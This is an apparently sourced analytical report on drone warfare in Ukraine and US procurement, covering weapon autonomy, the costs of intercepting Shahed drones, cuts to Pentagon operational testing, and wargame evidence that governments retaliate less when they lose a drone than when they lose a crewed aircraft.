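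The wreckage shows that no person was controlling the drone at the end of its flight, but not how narrowly its makers had defined its targets. They could have programmed it to attack any vehicle within a large area, or only something that looks like a tank at a particular crossroads.

Reports of how V2Us behave are less well supported. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and attacked. Bondar treats this as a sign that the drones chose the target themselves, as a group. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator could have seen the gathering and redirected the drones. The best evidence that V2Us fly without an operator dates from after this attack. V2Us may also keep formation by recognising painted marks on each other's wings, but Bondar notes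 that this is inferred from photographs and observed flights.

The number of V2Us in use is also uncertain. Beskrestnov said in mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That would be at most 1,500 a month, compared with the 170,000 or so FPV drones Russia was making each month. Most of what is known about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence and experts close to the army, who have an interest in showing that Russia is reckless and that Western chips still reach its factories. Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government. However, anyone with access to the wrecks could confirm that the modems are missing.

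Bondar's view has changed with the evidence. In March 2025, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. In June 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if they use different standards of autonomy. A drone that plans its whole mission and chooses how to strike is still some way off, but one that flies a route people gave it and then picks a target may well exist, and that is enough to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

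Other Russian claims look weaker. The maker of the Lancet says the drone can hit fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian drone boats, and one operator described switching on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attack on a boat thought a person had steered the drone all the way. The operator's account, if accurate, describes only final-approach guidance, because the operator had already picked the target.

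Public evidence that Ukrainian drones pick their own targets consists of ambitions and statements, with nothing as concrete as a wreck without a modem. ZIR's maker is working towards a drone that can fly, find a target and attack it on its own. It describes uploading missions to find and destroy targets within a set zone without any communication. The Fourth Law has a five-stage plan that starts with guidance for the final approach. Later stages add automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic takeoff and landing. An October 2026 Radio Svoboda headline translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". A month earlier, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, said that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Some Ukrainian units have probably tried drones that pick their own targets, but there is no good public evidence of how many,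 or under what rules.

### Too few pilots

Software takes over the last part of the flight because jamming can break the link to the operator. A shortage of trained people better explains why anyone would want software to choose the target too, since a person can do that before the link fails.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a typical FPV drone strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosives, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and ISW reports that Russian forces deliberately hunt Ukrainian drone crews. Ukraine can replace a drone in days, but replacing a pilot who hits the target half the time takes longer.

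Final-approach guidance eases this by reducing the skill pilots need. Bondar found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. But the guidance doesn't let each pilot fly many more drones. If it locks on 1 km from the target on a 10 km flight, the pilot still has to fly the first 9 km, and the crew remains three to six people. For one person to direct ten drones, software would have to fly the whole route and probably search for targets too, because nobody can watch ten video feeds properly.

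General Syrskyi wants Ukraine's drone forces to inflict up to 50,000 Russian casualties a month by the end of 2026. If each casualty takes one hit, ordinary pilots without guidance would need 250,000 to 500,000 launches a month. With guidance, at the claimed hit rate, they would need about 62,000 to 71,000, which is still more than 2,000 launches a day, each requiring a crew.

People can still make the decisions in an attack that puts no soldiers on the battlefield. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated remotely. Ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), and many of those were supply runs and evacuations. Such machines save lives at the front but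 need operators behind it, so as Ukraine uses more of them, it will increasingly want each operator to control several.

### What Ukraine says about the human decision

Ukrainian officers and officials told Bondar that they want as much autonomy as possible wherever it helps, with human input limited to the decision to attack. Bondar wrote in 2025 that people still make that decision. *Defining Autonomy* supports this with its account of a typical strike, in which a commander decides whether to attack.

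Bondar describes the Ukrainian practice as having a human in the loop, but explains that operators can override the autonomous functions. Being able to override an attack only puts the person on the loop. Operators also cannot override an attack once the drone has lost its link, which is when the software matters most. When a drone is jammed, the only human decision that counts is therefore the one made before lock-on.

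The promise is not a law either. In 2025 Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and its plan to replace soldiers with machines was a consensus among commanders rather than a formal written strategy. This probably helped Ukraine move quickly. It also means a unit that let its drones choose targets might not be breaking any specific rule on autonomy, though the laws of war would still apply to the drones' attacks.

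The tone has shifted since then. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in September 2026 by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. A month later, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. Ukraine's commanders would then have to decide whether "human input limited to engagement decisions" still means that a person chooses each target, or only that a person decides where to send the drones.

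## Long-range one-way drones and American mass purchasing

FPV drones rarely fly more than a few tens of kilometres. Russia hits power stations and ports far behind the front with a larger one-way attack drone, the Shahed, which Iran designed and Russia now builds as the Geran. The United States has also copied the Shahed, and it wants to buy one-way drones in numbers that no air force would consider for reusable aircraft.

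### A slow cruise missile

The basic Shahed-136 weighs 200 kg and carries a 50 kg warhead at about 180 km/h, some 100 metres above the ground, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026). Estimates of its range vary from about 1,000 to 2,500 km. Before launch, a crew enters the target's coordinates, and the drone flies there using satellite navigation. If Ukraine jams the signal near the target, the drone switches to inertial navigation, which calculates its position from its own movements and is less accurate.

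A person chooses the basic Shahed's target, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but the drone may arrive hours after that choice. A 1,000 km flight takes five and a half hours, and the basic model has no radio link through which anyone could call it off. The delay and the inability to recall the drone matter more when the target can move than when it is fixed, like a power station.

*Over 8,000 drones a month*, from the Ukrainian news site Frontliner, gives a price of $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. Leaked Iranian documents suggest that Russia agreed to pay nearly $200,000 each for the first ones. The Shahed is cheap because it is slow, has a small piston engine and uses simple electronics. The lack of a pilot explains almost none of the low price, since cruise missiles have no pilots either and typically cost $1 million or more.

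Russia mixes in even cheaper decoys, such as the Gerbera, which costs $2,000 to $3,000. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian air defences cannot tell a Gerbera from an attack drone. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40% were decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*).

### Bigger salvos, better defences, faster drones

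Russia's monthly launches rose from 1,900 to 5,300 in the year to October 2025, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*, and close to 20% of the drones were then hitting something. The largest night of 2025 brought 810 drones, as Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* records. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that publishes the monitor with Kyiv Dialogue, counted 892 in one wave in May 2026. Later issues, Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* and Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, allow a comparison:

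| Month | Drones launched | Got through | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,300 | about 1,060 | about 80% |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 634 | 92% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 571 | 90% |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | about 640 | 87% |

These figures come largely from the Ukrainian air force's own counts. "Stopped" includes drones that jamming sent astray, and the totals include decoys, so the share of real Shaheds that Ukraine stops could be higher or lower than reported. The changes over time are still informative. Between October and May, Russia launched 40% more drones, but 40% fewer got through. In July it launched 15% fewer than in June, but more got through.

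The jet engine is the most likely reason for the July reversal. Welsch reports that the Geran-4 flies about three times as fast as the propeller version, and Frontliner gives speeds of up to 500 km/h for the jet models. Jets made up about 15% of Russia's long-range drones in June and two-thirds of some salvos by August, according to Janes. On one night in mid-November, Russia launched 132 drones, including 78 jets, and Ukraine stopped 106 of the 132, or 80%, according to УНН's *рф атакувала Україну 132 дронами* (2026).

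The Geran-4 also brings back a human operator, at least in principle. It has a wide-angle camera for picking targets and the same kind of final-approach guidance as FPV drones, though it flies hundreds of kilometres.

Ukraine now launches huge drone salvos too. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November 2026, a record by its own count (EconoTimes, *Russia Reports Record 1,336 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight*, 2026). It reported shooting down another 1,246 later that month (CBS News, *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine*, 2026). The ministry has reason to exaggerate its successes, but it is unlikely to have invented attacks of that size on Russian territory.

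### What one salvo costs to stop

Armed forces use the cost-exchange ratio to compare the two sides' spending. It is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it. A ratio above 1 means the defender is spending more.

Russia sent about 400 drones on each of four nights in February 2026, and Ukraine stopped at least 89% of them each night, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*. Suppose Russia launches 240 Shaheds at $60,000 each and 160 decoys at $2,500 each, and Ukraine stops 360 of the 400. The salvo costs Russia $14.8 million, or $37,000 per drone.

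The weapons a defender can use against these drones vary widely in price. A Patriot PAC-3 missile costs about $4 million, according to US Army budget documents. The AIM-120, which Ukraine launches from the ground and American drone wingmen have fired in tests, costs about $1 million. Ukrainian makers have quoted prices of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for an interceptor drone, a small, fast drone that an operator steers into the attacker.

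| Defender uses | Assumption | Cost of stopping 360 | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles | One per drone | $1,440 million | 97 |
| AIM-120 missiles | One per drone | $360 million | 24 |
| Interceptor drones, pessimistic | Four per drone, $5,000 each | $7.2 million | 0.5 |
| Interceptor drones, optimistic | Two per drone, $2,500 each | $1.8 million | 0.1 |

The defender breaks even at about $41,000 for each drone stopped. Interceptor drones at $2,500 apiece could miss 15 times out of 16, and the defender would still spend less than the attacker. No plausible improvement would bring missiles down to that price. The decoys widen the gap. A $1 million missile fired at a $2,500 Gerbera costs 400 times as much as its target.

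The ratio excludes the cost of radars, launchers and crews. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* puts the cost of equipping one American base of 25 square miles against drones, most of them smaller than a Shahed, at $74 million, plus $5 million a year. The ratio also excludes the value of whatever the drone would have hit. A government that fires a $4 million missile to save a block of flats has not wasted its money, even if the Shahed cost far less.

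Scarcity is a bigger problem than price. Stopping that salvo with Patriots would use more than half of a year's American production at recent rates. Ukraine needs Patriots for ballistic missiles, which little else can stop. In April 2026 it intercepted only 17% of these missiles, down from an average of 37% in the first quarter, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation suggests heavy American use of interceptors against Iran may have contributed to the drop. So Ukraine stops most drones with guns, jamming and cheap interceptors. By February 2026 interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the drones it brought down.

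The United States was less well prepared. Iranian drones got through advanced American air defences in the Gulf and caused billions of dollars in damage, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Ukrainian interceptors and specialists then helped defend the bases.

The advantage may not last, because most interceptor drones cannot catch a jet. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month. Russia imports some of their engines from China at considerable expense, so it is giving up some of the Shahed's low cost to get past inexpensive defences. Ukraine will need faster interceptors, which will also cost more. Whether the ratio stays below 1 depends on how fast each side's costs rise.

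Even with cheap drones, each hit can be expensive because it takes many launches. In June 2026 Russian drones struck 485 objects, one for every 12 drones launched. At an average of $37,000 per drone, each hit cost about $440,000. That is still less than the price of most cruise missiles, but hundreds of times the cost of a hit with a guided FPV drone.

### Seconds per decision

Attackers send large salvos to overwhelm the defence. According to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 8 November 2025* (2025), Russia almost certainly aims to saturate the defence, partly so that its better missiles get through behind the drones.

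CBO puts the range at which a radar can reliably detect small drones at about 6 miles (10 km). A Shahed covers that distance in a little over three minutes and a jet version in about 70 seconds. If 20 arrive together and one crew deals with them in turn, it has about ten seconds for each Shahed, or three and a half for each jet. (Radar should see a Shahed from further away than a smaller drone, and Ukraine tracks many of them for hours as they cross the country. But somebody still has to decide, near the end, which gun or interceptor goes after which drone.)

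Nobody can identify a target, choose a weapon and check the line of fire in three and a half seconds, 20 times in a row. Software can combine the radar tracks, rank them by danger and assign an interceptor to each. The person then moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop", either approving a list of pairings instead of each shot or watching the system fire and intervening if something looks wrong.

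There is a good argument for accepting this in defence. Destroying a drone kills nobody on board, and an interceptor wasted on a decoy costs a few thousand dollars. Ukraine also closed its skies to airliners in 2022, which removes the worst mistake a defender could make, shooting one down.

The argument weakens where civilian or friendly aircraft are flying. In 2003 a Patriot crew under time pressure accepted a false label for a British Tornado and shot it down. Fully automatic fire would have removed the crew's chance to doubt the label. On radar, a propeller drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres looks little like a fighter, but a jet drone flying high at 500 km/h looks much more like one. Faster drones therefore give crews less time to decide whether to fire and make that decision harder.

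CBO warns that anti-aircraft missiles also carry a high risk of harming bystanders on the ground. Interceptor drones are safer because most have no large warhead or rocket motor, but the wreckage and the attacker's explosives still fall to the ground. A person choosing where to intercept might wait until the drone has passed a village, but software will do so only if someone has supplied the village's location.

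### American attempts to buy in bulk

The first big American programme, Replicator, predates the war with Iran. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023. It was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. These would operate in the air, on land and at sea, and offset China's advantage in numbers.

Press reports at the time said that Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, and blamed the shortfall on high prices, slow production and unreliable equipment. Its first publicly named purchase was the Switchblade 600, a one-way drone that the Army was already buying. Replicator seems to have done more to speed existing products through the bureaucracy than to create the factories needed to make them by the thousand. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new organisation,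 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, has gone better. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, developed it from a target drone that imitated the Shahed, and officials have put its price at about $35,000. At that price, the Air Force could buy 800 for the cost of one $28 million wingman, though they could not do its job.

American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran (Simkins, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, 2026). In July they attacked Iran with one-way aerial drones again, this time together with one-way drone boats, according to *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (Egypt Independent, 2026). In October the Iranian army said it had shot down a LUCAS drone over the port of Bandar Abbas, and Iranian state media published a photograph of what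 they said was the wreck. The United States had not confirmed the loss when DeCamp reported the claim (*Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, 2026).

Combat use is good evidence that LUCAS works well enough to launch at a real enemy, but much weaker evidence that most of the drones reach their targets. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the US Army now plans to fire long-range one-way drones at targets such as warships. Warships move and shoot back, so they are much harder to hit than a building with known coordinates.

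Drone Dominance, a programme worth about $1 billion, is for small, short-range attack drones. The Pentagon's plan, published in December 2025, has four rounds of purchases, each after a competitive trial:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 5 |
| Drones | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Target price per drone | $5,000 | $2,300 |
| Total | $150 million | $345 million |

These are very large orders by American standards, but Ukraine made about 250,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, so the last round equals about 18 days of Ukrainian production. The target price of $2,300 is also more than six times what a basic Ukrainian FPV drone costs. American drones may have better radios and contain no Chinese parts, which would justify some of the difference, but a larger share of them would have to hit their targets to give the same value for money.

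Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026) describes plans, which need Congress's approval, to raise spending on drones and the arms industry by tens of billions of dollars in 2027. Williams's *Under new management* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in July 2026 to put its uncrewed programmes under a single manager.

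On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that it would be the American military's 12th combatant command, the highest level of operational headquarters. It is also meant to have some of the powers of an armed service, such as buying its own equipment, so that the people who fight with drones can change what they order within weeks. The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to establish it, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

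A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its leaders set out the schedule in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress about the command's powers.
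- **7 January 2027:** nominate a commander.
- **1 October 2027:** begin initial operations.

If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange". None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

### How much time the missing crew saves

Uncrewed aircraft do reach the field faster than crewed ones:

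| Aircraft | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS | Public unveiling, July 2025 | First combat, February 2026 | 7 months |
| American drone wingmen | Prototype contracts, April 2024 | Production orders, June 2026 | 26 months |
| Kizilelma | Production line, March 2022 | First deliveries, November 2026 | 56 months |
| F-35 | Development contract, October 2001 | First squadron ready, July 2015 | Almost 14 years |

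The comparison is rough because the milestones differ. It also overstates the effect of having no pilot, because LUCAS copies a proven design and does one simple thing, while the F-35 is a stealth fighter in three versions with millions of lines of software. An uncrewed F-35 would also have taken many years. The Kizilelma, which is closer to a fighter, took eight times as long as LUCAS.

Some of the time saved on testing is justified, because some tests exist only to protect a crew. Other tests protect the people who launch the drone or live under its route, and removing the pilot is no reason to shorten them.

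| Test | What it protects | Without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection seat, oxygen and cabin pressure | The pilot | Drop it |
| Structural fatigue over thousands of hours | The pilot and the investment | Shorten it, or drop it for one-way drones |
| Surviving enemy fire | Mostly the pilot | Test only what the mission needs |
| Arming and fuzing of the warhead | Launch crews | Keep it |
| Batteries, fuel and launch rockets | Launch crews, ships and depots | Keep it |
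| Navigation under jamming | People along the route | Keep it |
| Behaviour after a lost link | People along the route | Keep it |
| Target recognition | Civilians and friendly troops | Expand it as software does more |

American law already reflects part of this distinction. It requires survivability tests under realistic fire for major systems with features that protect their users, and a one-way drone has no such features. Weapons that can choose their own targets face a separate senior review.

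Mass purchasing makes the remaining tests more important. A dangerous fault that occurs once in 1,000 launches might never appear in a small fleet, but it would occur about 150 times in 150,000 launches. With a long-range drone, each occurrence could put a live warhead in the wrong place. Russian drones that have come down in NATO countries, by accident or design, show how far a one-way drone can stray.

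Defects are also harder to find before combat in expendable drones than in reusable aircraft. A fighter has usually flown many hours before its first combat mission, so mechanics have had time to discover its faults, but a one-way drone may make its first flight on the day of the attack. The only way to learn how reliable a batch is, short of using it in war, is to fly a sample.

Cheap drones are cheap to test. If 29 drones from a batch fly successfully in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that at least nine in ten of the batch work. For LUCAS, that test would use about $1 million worth of drones. To be equally confident that at least 99 in 100 work, engineers would need 299 successes in a row, using about $10.5 million worth. Neither sum is large for a programme that buys thousands of drones, and with enough launchers neither test need take long.

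### Accidents and the testing office

Tests of the new American systems have turned up serious faults. In August 2025 Reuters reported that during a Navy trial off California one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Such faults can also endanger people, who are usually close to uncrewed machines. In a separate accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing boat, throwing its captain into the water.

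Press reports in November 2025 described two crashes of Anduril's Altius drone in Air Force tests in Florida, and a 22-acre fire in Oregon that began during a test of the company's interceptor drone. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. That is a reasonable defence of the crashes, because a test range is the right place for them, but it is less reassuring about the fire, which can harm nearby land and people whatever the company learns from the test.

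The Pentagon office that is supposed to notice such problems, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. It checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office approves their plans and reports the results to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) recounts in a letter demanding that the cuts be reversed.

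In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number has since recovered to 45, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office* (2025) reports that 82 civilians worked there before the order, so many posts were already vacant and the office lost fewer people than posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, shows that the air warfare team fell from 14 posts to 4, then recovered to 6.

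The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The greater worry for drones is that by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. Staff told the auditors that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. GAO warns of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", meaning defects that nobody has recorded.

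The Pentagon now wants to cut funding for operational testing as well. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget table for military research, lists $336 million for it in 2026 and $112 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds. The research budget as a whole would rise steeply, and the testing office's share of it would fall from about 24 cents of every $100 in 2025 to about 3 cents in 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not passed the 2027 defence bills by summer 2026, so the cut was still a proposal.

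Outsiders can also see less, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken all its public annual reports off its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the complaints from Congress. Senator Warren and Representative Norcross, who wrote the letter, are Democrats and critics of Hegseth, but the staffing figures come from GAO and the budget figures from the Pentagon.

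### Delay costs lives too

Hegseth defends this approach by arguing that slow purchasing is also dangerous. In November 2025, as Scanlon reports, he said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This means the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that soldiers spend less time without equipment they need. The order to cut the testing office called some of its work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons.

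The argument is persuasive, particularly for defences. American bases in the Gulf needed cheap interceptors before the Iranian drones arrived, and one that worked 70% of the time would have been far better than none. Russia began mass production of the Geran-4 in January 2026 and was sending it in large numbers by August. An interceptor that took three years to certify would arrive after Russia had stopped using the drone it was designed to stop. The Senate Appropriations Committee shares Hegseth's impatience. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

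But it is an argument for testing faster, which the cuts do not obviously achieve. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers from the start of a programme and testing in short, repeated rounds, so that engineers find faults while they are easy to fix. An office with six people for all of air warfare would struggle to join every programme that early. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but by August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to the senator's letter.

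The savings are small compared with the spending they are supposed to speed up. The proposed budget is $236 million below the 2025 budget, a smaller reduction than the $300 million a year in savings that Hegseth promised in his order. That $236 million would buy about 6,700 LUCAS drones if the Pentagon spent it all on them.

Skipping the tests to save time can also lead to deaths that moving faster was meant to prevent. Suppose a commander needs ten drones to reach a missile battery before a crewed aircraft flies past it. The commander believes that eight in ten work and therefore launches 13. If only five in ten work, six or seven arrive, and the battery may still be firing when the pilot gets there.

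## Wargames on the loss of a drone and the loss of a crew

If armed forces are going to lose drones by the thousand, it matters a great deal how governments react when another state shoots one down. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and US Air Force reserve officer, predicts that governments will retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. This hypothesis, called remote-controlled restraint, concerns crises short of war in which a drone does a job that a crewed aircraft might otherwise have done.

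Real incidents are hard to compare. Russia barely reacted when Turkey shot down one of its drones in 2015, and reacted strongly when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later, but the two incidents also differed in other ways. Lin-Greenberg therefore invented an incident and varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

### One missile, seven teams

Twenty-eight people with military experience, half of whom had professional experience of air defence or drone operations, took part in the autumn of 2017. Lin-Greenberg assigned them at random to seven teams of three to five. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

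In the scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile hits an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft that does similar work, and that its crew of four had died. The briefings were otherwise identical.

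None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. One moved its surveillance flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, and armed retaliation if Katunia attacked again. A third protested, put American forces on higher alert and sent another reconnaissance flight. The fourth staged a show of force near the border.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended limited strikes. One chose military hangars, hoping to do damage without killing many people. Another chose a single missile launcher and would have hit it from Dakastani airspace. The third would have attacked only Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three would have sent troops into Katunia to bring the bodies back.

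The drone team that threatened sanctions also wanted fighters to escort later drones. This was one of the milder plans, but it would have put American crews within range of the missiles that the drone had kept them away from.

### Why the drone teams held back

Lin-Greenberg expected two mechanisms, one instrumental and one emotional, to produce the difference. The instrumental mechanism is that states retaliate to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons that would be used in it or by deterring the attacker, and they have less need to do this after a small loss. The emotional mechanism is that angry people want to punish whoever hurt them and will take bigger risks to do it, and losing a drone should make them less angry than losing a crew.

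Note-takers recorded the discussions, and the article lists which teams raised each motive:

| In the discussion or the plan | Drone teams (of 4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (of 3) | Does it fit the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 | Mostly |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate | 4 | 2 | Only partly |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 | No |
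| Military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 | Mostly |

The prediction that teams would care less about looking weak after losing a drone failed. Three of the four teams that had lost one worried about it, and they rejected doing nothing. One Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and the teams thought they could show resolve without bombing anyone.

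The evidence for the emotional mechanism is mostly in the teams' tone. Drone teams made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), while an Army colonel on one of the other teams said "the gloves are off". Nobody talked openly of revenge, though Lin-Greenberg suggests that training in the laws of war may discourage soldiers from using such language. The team that chose the single missile launcher overruled a member who wanted to move forces into position first and fire only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. It recommended its strike without any recorded wish to punish, so anger doesn't seem to be necessary for a strike.

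The notes better support the instrumental mechanism, but it doesn't fully explain why teams that lost a drone were less eager to destroy the launcher than teams that lost a crew. A launcher that has just destroyed a Predator can destroy a crewed aircraft the next day, so teams that cared only about preventing future attacks should have wanted to destroy it nearly as much in either case. Perhaps the teams that lost a crew learned something new about Katunia's intentions from its willingness to kill Americans. Or perhaps the deaths made them want to hit back, and weakening the enemy was a respectable reason to give. It is hard to tell which from notes on what people said in a meeting.

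### How much seven games can prove

Lin-Greenberg (2019) acknowledges in *Game of Drones* that the sample is too small for statistical analysis, but a rough check on the main result is possible. Suppose that the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes. If the aircraft were assigned by a simple draw, the chance that exactly those three teams would get the crewed one is 1 in 35.

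That figure counts the team that would have attacked only forces blocking the recovery. If that team is not counted as attacking, the result is two out of three against none out of four, and the chance rises to 1 in 7. The dissertation behind the article, Lin-Greenberg's *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), also reports that one drone team agreed to destroy the missile site, then changed its mind for fear of escalation. The difference between the groups is probably real, but smaller than a count of three out of three against none out of four makes it look.

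Turning notes into ticks in a table also takes judgement. The 2019 article says no drone team took steps to recover the wreckage, while the 2022 article says one team planned to recover or destroy it if that proved easy. To reduce this problem, the note-takers asked every team the same questions in interviews afterwards.

The games also measured only a first response, because Katunia never replied, and escalation depends on what the other side does next. All the players were planners on the American side, not politicians who have to face voters. Planners decide which options reach a president, so their preferences matter, but a president may choose differently.

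Another difficulty is that the two versions differed in several ways at once. The crewed aircraft had people aboard, those people died, and it cost $17 million, compared with just over $4 million for the Predator. The teams that lost a crew never mentioned money, but the drone teams described the Predator as old and mostly disposable, and one officer said that the loss of an "extremely sensitive" aircraft might justify special forces or a strike. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from the Predator being cheap and out of date, and teams might not show the same restraint after losing a secret stealth drone.

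### A rescued pilot and a dead one

Surveys can separate these causes better because it is easy to add another version of the story. In the dissertation, Lin-Greenberg told 78 military officers that a rival had shot down an American aircraft in international airspace. It was either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2, whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose among five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. A further 1,609 members of the American public answered the same question. (Some read about a weak rival and some about a strong one. The table combines them.)

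| What the United States lost | Officers: nothing or a protest | Officers: airstrike | Public: nothing or a protest | Public: airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 42% | 21% | 56% | 8% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 21% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 14% | 57% | 22% | 27% |

Having a pilot aboard is enough to turn most people against responding with only a protest, even if the pilot survives. The pilot's death makes little difference to that view, but it makes a large difference to support for an airstrike. A person's presence and a person's death therefore have separate effects, which the wargames could not separate because all four crew members died.

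Each group of officers had about 20 members, so one person's answer shifts a figure by about five percentage points. The figures for the public are much more reliable and follow nearly the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (nothing) to 5 (an airstrike), the officers' average response was 1.1 points milder to a lost drone than to a dead pilot, and the public's was 0.9 points milder.

Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting down a crewed aircraft still matters when the pilot is rescued, because the state that fired has shown that it is willing to kill and the pilot survived by luck.

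The Global Hawk costs far more than a Predator, but people in the survey still reacted much more mildly to losing one than to losing a U-2. Whether a pilot was aboard seems to have mattered more to them than the price of the aircraft. But a fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site over the loss of a drone, a minority view that doesn't show up when a team has to agree on one plan.

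The 2022 article repeats the experiment with 158 officers and finds the same pattern. It shows the averages only in a graph, so the earlier figures are better for judging the size of the effect.

### More flights and more shootdowns

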